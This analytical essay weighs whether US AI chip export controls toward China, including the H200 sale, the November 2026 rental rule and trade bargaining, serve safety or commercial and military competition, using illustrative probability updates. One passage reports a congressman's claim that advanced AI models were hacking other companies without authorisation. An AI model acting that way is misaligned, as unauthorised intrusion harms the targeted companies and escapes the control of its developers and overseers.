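The Biden administration came closest to using the lead for restraint in October 2023, when it widened chip controls and ordered American companies to report large training runs, but neither measure depended on the other. President Trump kept the restriction on chip sales, which lengthened the lead, and dropped the reporting requirement.

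When Trump refused to sign the vetting order in May 2026, he gave the lead itself as a reason, and a longer lead would not remove that reason. It is still possible that a government with a two-year lead might behave differently, and a defender can argue that the lead has never been long enough to test the idea.

Accidents have done more than the lead to prompt proposals for domestic rules. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Representative Ted Lieu argued for passing it this year because advanced closed models were already hacking other companies without authorisation, according to an article on his office's website. His reason does not depend on how far behind China is.

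## What evidence would separate a safety policy from a competition policy

The same chip controls and light domestic rules could serve either a safety strategy or a competition strategy. In a safety strategy, the government denies China chips to gain time. It leaves American developers mostly alone for now so that they don't use up that time early, but it intends to restrain them once their systems become dangerous enough or the lead is secure. In a competition strategy, the government wants richer American companies and a stronger American military, and it has no plan to restrain American developers later. Its officials may still talk about safety because that makes the controls easier to defend.

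The two aims of a competition strategy sometimes conflict. A government that cares most about money will sell China chips if the price is good, while one that cares most about military power will refuse.

Evidence can distinguish a safety policy from a competition policy only if it is more likely under one than the other. A speech calling chip controls vital to national security doesn't help, because officials would give it under either policy. Light regulation in 2026 doesn't help much either, because a government that planned to regulate after gaining a long lead would also have few rules while its lead was only a few months. Six questions are more useful.

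| Test | Safety strategy predicts | Competition strategy predicts | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the controls hold when they cost revenue? | The government refuses profitable sales | It allows profitable sales, unless it puts military power first | Intent and effect |
| Does the government trade them for commercial concessions? | It relaxes them only for safety commitments | It relaxes them for minerals, farm purchases or lower tariffs | Intent |
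| Do officials name a trigger for restraint at home? | They say what lead or danger would bring binding rules | They name none | Intent |
| Does domestic oversight grow as the lead grows? | Rules get stricter | Rules stay light, and officials credit them for the lead | Intent and effect |
| Does the government guard against theft and copying as seriously as chip sales? | Developers must meet costly security standards | Companies get help protecting their products but few costly duties | Effect |
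| Does it use its strength to seek safety agreements? | It offers limits on its own AI in return for verified Chinese ones | It talks but avoids limits | Intent and effect |

Publishing the conditions under which officials would regulate domestic labs would show what they intend, but it wouldn't reduce the risk until someone acted on it. Better protection against theft would lower the risk even if officials wanted it only to protect profits.

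### The H200 decision

The US government had to choose between earning revenue from the Nvidia H200 and strictly controlling its export. The chip does arithmetic about as fast as the older H100 but has more memory. Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025 and said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's most advanced ones, according to ABC News. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and its competitor AMD the roughly comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026, when it began judging such applications on their merits instead of presuming it would refuse them.

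The Bureau of Industry and Security's conditions mostly protect American supply. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that American customers need. Its shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export. The buyer must screen its customers so that prohibited companies cannot use the chips remotely.

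None of the listed conditions concerns how the buyer tests or safeguards the AI models it trains. A government with a safety strategy could have asked for testing and safeguards in return for the chips.

Trump gave commercial reasons for allowing H200 chip sales to China. He said the sales would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

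By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military, were to get a combined 272,000. These approvals fit poorly with the view that the controls are mainly about military power, and also with the view that they are about safety.

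BIS approved only about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Nvidia says the process took over half a year and came with strict conditions. A government that wanted only money would presumably have approved more chips, and sooner.

The approvals could have mattered. By Epoch AI's figures, China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a tenfold compute advantage is worth eight months, which assumes that compute explains the whole lead, the approved chips would have shortened it by

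8 × log₁₀(2.88 ÷ 2.00) ≈ 1.3 months

Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China, which by the same formula shortened the US lead by about two days. Beijing may be part of the reason so few arrived. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted David Sacks's view that China was "rejecting" the chip. The export decision is therefore much better evidence of what officials were willing to sell than of any harm to the lead.

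One possible safety argument for the sale is that if Chinese developers build on American chips, Washington keeps the power to cut off new supplies in an emergency. Sacks's 2025 defence of selling China a weaker chip was a commercial version of this argument. So a safety strategy makes the sale unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

### Putting numbers on the sale

Suppose someone starts out undecided, giving a 50% chance that the policy is mainly about safety, 25% that it is mainly about military power and 25% that it is mainly about money. This person thinks a government after money would have approved the sale with 80% probability, and a government with either of the other aims with 20%. Multiplying each starting chance by the probability of the sale gives

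safety: 50% × 20% = 10%

military power: 25% × 20% = 5%

money: 25% × 80% = 20%

These add up to 35%. Dividing each by that total gives new chances of 29% for safety, 14% for military power and 57% for money.

The sale makes money the most likely motive. Safety is still exactly twice as likely as military power, because a government with either aim would probably have refused to sell. Most decisions about chips have this limitation, because someone who fears an AI catastrophe and someone who fears the Chinese army will usually want the same controls. Strict controls therefore don't show which fear motivated them. The government's actions at home are more informative.

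### The tightening of November 2026

The November rule on renting chips abroad put both revenue and the trade talks at risk, so a government interested only in money had good reason to delay it. The rule came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

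The timing has another explanation, however. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented chips to Alibaba. Nvidia reinstated him later in the month. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department counter criticism. Even a government with little interest in denying China chips might have acted under that pressure.

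Officials also seem to disagree about how strict to be. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to Stan. PBS News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia chips from China. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that Beijing believes divisions inside the administration helped drive the new curbs.

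The exemption for commercial recommender systems is some evidence that the rule was meant to reduce danger. Recommending videos and products is a huge business, and a government trying to hold back the Chinese economy would have little reason to exempt it. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that these systems do not pose the same national security threat.

Four days after the rule's release, however, Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s despite having approvals, but BIS can still license them. The administration thus restricted the renting of chips abroad but kept a legal route for selling them into China, even though Washington can cut off a customer more easily when the chips are rented.

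Suppose a government seeking safety or military power would have issued the November rule with 80% probability, and one seeking money would have issued it with 60% probability, given the scandal. The undecided person's probabilities then become 33% for safety, 17% for military power and 50% for money. Without the scandal, the 60% might have been 20%, and the rule would have exactly cancelled the effect of the H200 sale. How much the rule should count in the government's favour therefore depends heavily on how much the scandal raised the chance that a government seeking money would issue it.

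### Chip controls in the trade talks

The US government has already traded away one export control, at least temporarily. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies as part of the truce with China over rare earths. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, so it now expires on the same day as the suspension, 10 January 2027.

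The government clearly used an export control as leverage, but trading it did little damage to the effort to deny China advanced chips. Selling these chips to Chinese subsidiaries still requires a licence, so the control the government traded matters more for other goods.

The H200 decision is harder to classify. It came within weeks of a summit, but the announced return was a share of the proceeds, not a Chinese concession. Chatham House argues that the Biden and Trump administrations both saw advanced chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. It considers Trump's approach erratic, with his administration relaxing controls while Congress pushed to tighten them.

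Releasing a strict rule just before a summit also fits both strategies. A government might do it because it refuses to let diplomacy delay a safety measure, or because it wants something to give up in negotiations. What it does with the rule afterwards is better evidence of its motive. So far the United States has not given up its rule. The Shenzhen meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

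The January deadline is a better test. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the September extension pushed technology restrictions into the next round of talks, along with tariffs, rare earths and Chinese purchases. Bessent had complained that China was behind on a promise to buy $17 billion of farm goods other than soybeans. Relaxing the rental rule to get those purchases would be hard to reconcile with a safety strategy, which would instead call for relaxing it in return for inspections of Chinese training runs.

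### The reasons officials give

The official reasons for the controls have changed several times:

- In October 2023, BIS wanted to restrict Beijing's access to chips "critical for military advantage", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
- In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to give access to those who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.
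- In January 2026, BIS justified the H200 rule by the need to maintain American "technological superiority".
- In November 2026, it wanted to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, which could support military and intelligence work.

The Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, came closest to having a safety purpose because it offered chips in exchange for precautions. The H200 rule is the most openly competitive of the four and the only one that loosened the controls.

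These statements are weak evidence of motive, because BIS has to justify its rules under a law about national security and foreign policy. An official who mainly feared that an AI system would escape its developer's control would still write about national security. But the official could have listed a Chinese developer losing control of its AI as one of the threats, and none of these statements mentions it. That counts slightly against the view that the rules are a safety policy.

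### The tests at home

No federal order or chip rule appears to name a lead, an AI ability or a level of danger that would bring in binding rules for American developers. The government might have a trigger in mind and keep it private, or it might not yet know what the trigger should be. Suppose that a government with a safety strategy would have named none by now with 50% probability, and a government with either of the other aims with 95%. The undecided person's chances then change as follows:

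| Evidence so far | Safety | Military power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| H200 sale | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| November rule | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| No trigger for restraint | 21% | 20% | 59% |

The missing trigger is the only evidence here that separates safety from military power as the policy's aim. These probabilities are guesses to show the method. Someone who started out 90% confident that the policy was about safety could accept all of them and still be about 70% confident. The H200 sale counts only once, even though it bears on both revenue and bargaining, because it was one decision.

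Nobody has yet been able to test whether oversight grows with the US lead, because the lead has not clearly grown since 2023, so a defender of the policy can fairly say that the time for domestic rules has not arrived. But Trump cited the lead when he refused to sign the vetting order in May, which suggests that he would not impose rules even with a longer lead.

The November rule removed the export control on model weights that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created. This did little direct harm to protection against theft, because a licence requirement doesn't stop thieves. The larger gap is that no federal law requires American developers to protect their models well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. That gap makes the policy less effective, because copying may do more than smuggled or rented chips to keep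 Chinese developers close. It is weaker evidence of the policy's intent, because a government that cared only about military power would also want the models guarded. The neglect fits best with a reluctance to impose costs on companies.

In June, BIS barred foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models over a possible weakness in their safeguards. Officials were evidently willing to act on a danger even when doing so heavily burdened an American developer. But BIS treated the problem as one of foreign access, although an American criminal could have used the same weakness.

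The US government has held AI talks with China and, AsiaOne reports, reached a narrow agreement on military decisions, but it has not offered to limit how fast American companies develop AI.

### Mixed motives and real effects

Even if all this evidence strongly suggested that the government's motive was money or military power, the policy might still make a catastrophe less likely. The simple calculation with a leader and a follower doesn't depend on why the government denied the chips. If a Chinese victory would be more dangerous than an American one, keeping China behind reduces the risk even if the officials responsible are thinking only about factory jobs.

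The policy may also have no single motive. The administration includes people who want to sell chips and people who want to stop selling them, and their disagreement can produce a policy that no one planned as a whole.

Motive still helps to predict what a government will do with a lead, and Gan's main scenario gives an idea of how much that matters. If American developers race at full speed, removing the foreign rival completely lowers the risk from 80% to 75%, a gain of five percentage points. If they are willing to hold back, it lowers the risk from 29%, the result of a 12-month pause spent on safety, to 6%. That is a gain of 23 points. With a probability *q* that the government would use the lead for restraint, perfect denial is worth

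5 × (1 − *q*) + 23 × *q* = 5 + 18*q* percentage points

At a *q* of 10%, denial is worth about seven points, and at 50% it is worth 14. Evidence that the government is after money is therefore a good reason to expect only a small part of the benefit that the safety argument promises, but it doesn't show that denying China chips is harmful. A low *q* also makes light regulation at home look worse, because nobody should count on stricter rules later.

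### What should change people's minds

Defenders of the policy should become less confident that it aims to improve safety if the government relaxes the rental rule in exchange for Chinese purchases of farm goods or access to rare earths. The same is true if the United States gains a lead of more than a year and the government places no new obligations on American developers, or if the government refuses to consider a verifiable Chinese offer of mutual limits. Any of these would be likely under a competition strategy and hard to explain under a safety strategy.

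A critic of the government's motives should reconsider if officials commit in writing to restrain American labs once a stated condition is met, especially if a company is close to meeting it. A compulsory security standard that American developers opposed would also count, though mostly as evidence that the policy works better than the critic thought. Chip controls that survived a serious Chinese cut-off of minerals would count for more.

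Critics who object to the policy's effects more than its motives should give less weight to a written trigger than to a delay in training that developers would not have made without a longer lead. A defender who relies only on effects can discount the H200 decision because so few chips arrived, but should worry if Chinese models are no further behind once their developers have no more models trained on rented chips to draw on.

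BIS's licensing decisions under the rental rule will provide some of the earliest evidence, since existing operators need licences by 17 February 2027. BIS could refuse nearly all of them, approve them for a fee, or approve them on condition that the customer tests its models and reports accidents. Refusals would fit either a safety strategy or a military one, and a fee would repeat the H200 bargain. Testing conditions would be the first sign in these controls since the Diffusion Rule that the government wanted to make Chinese AI safer as well as slow its development.
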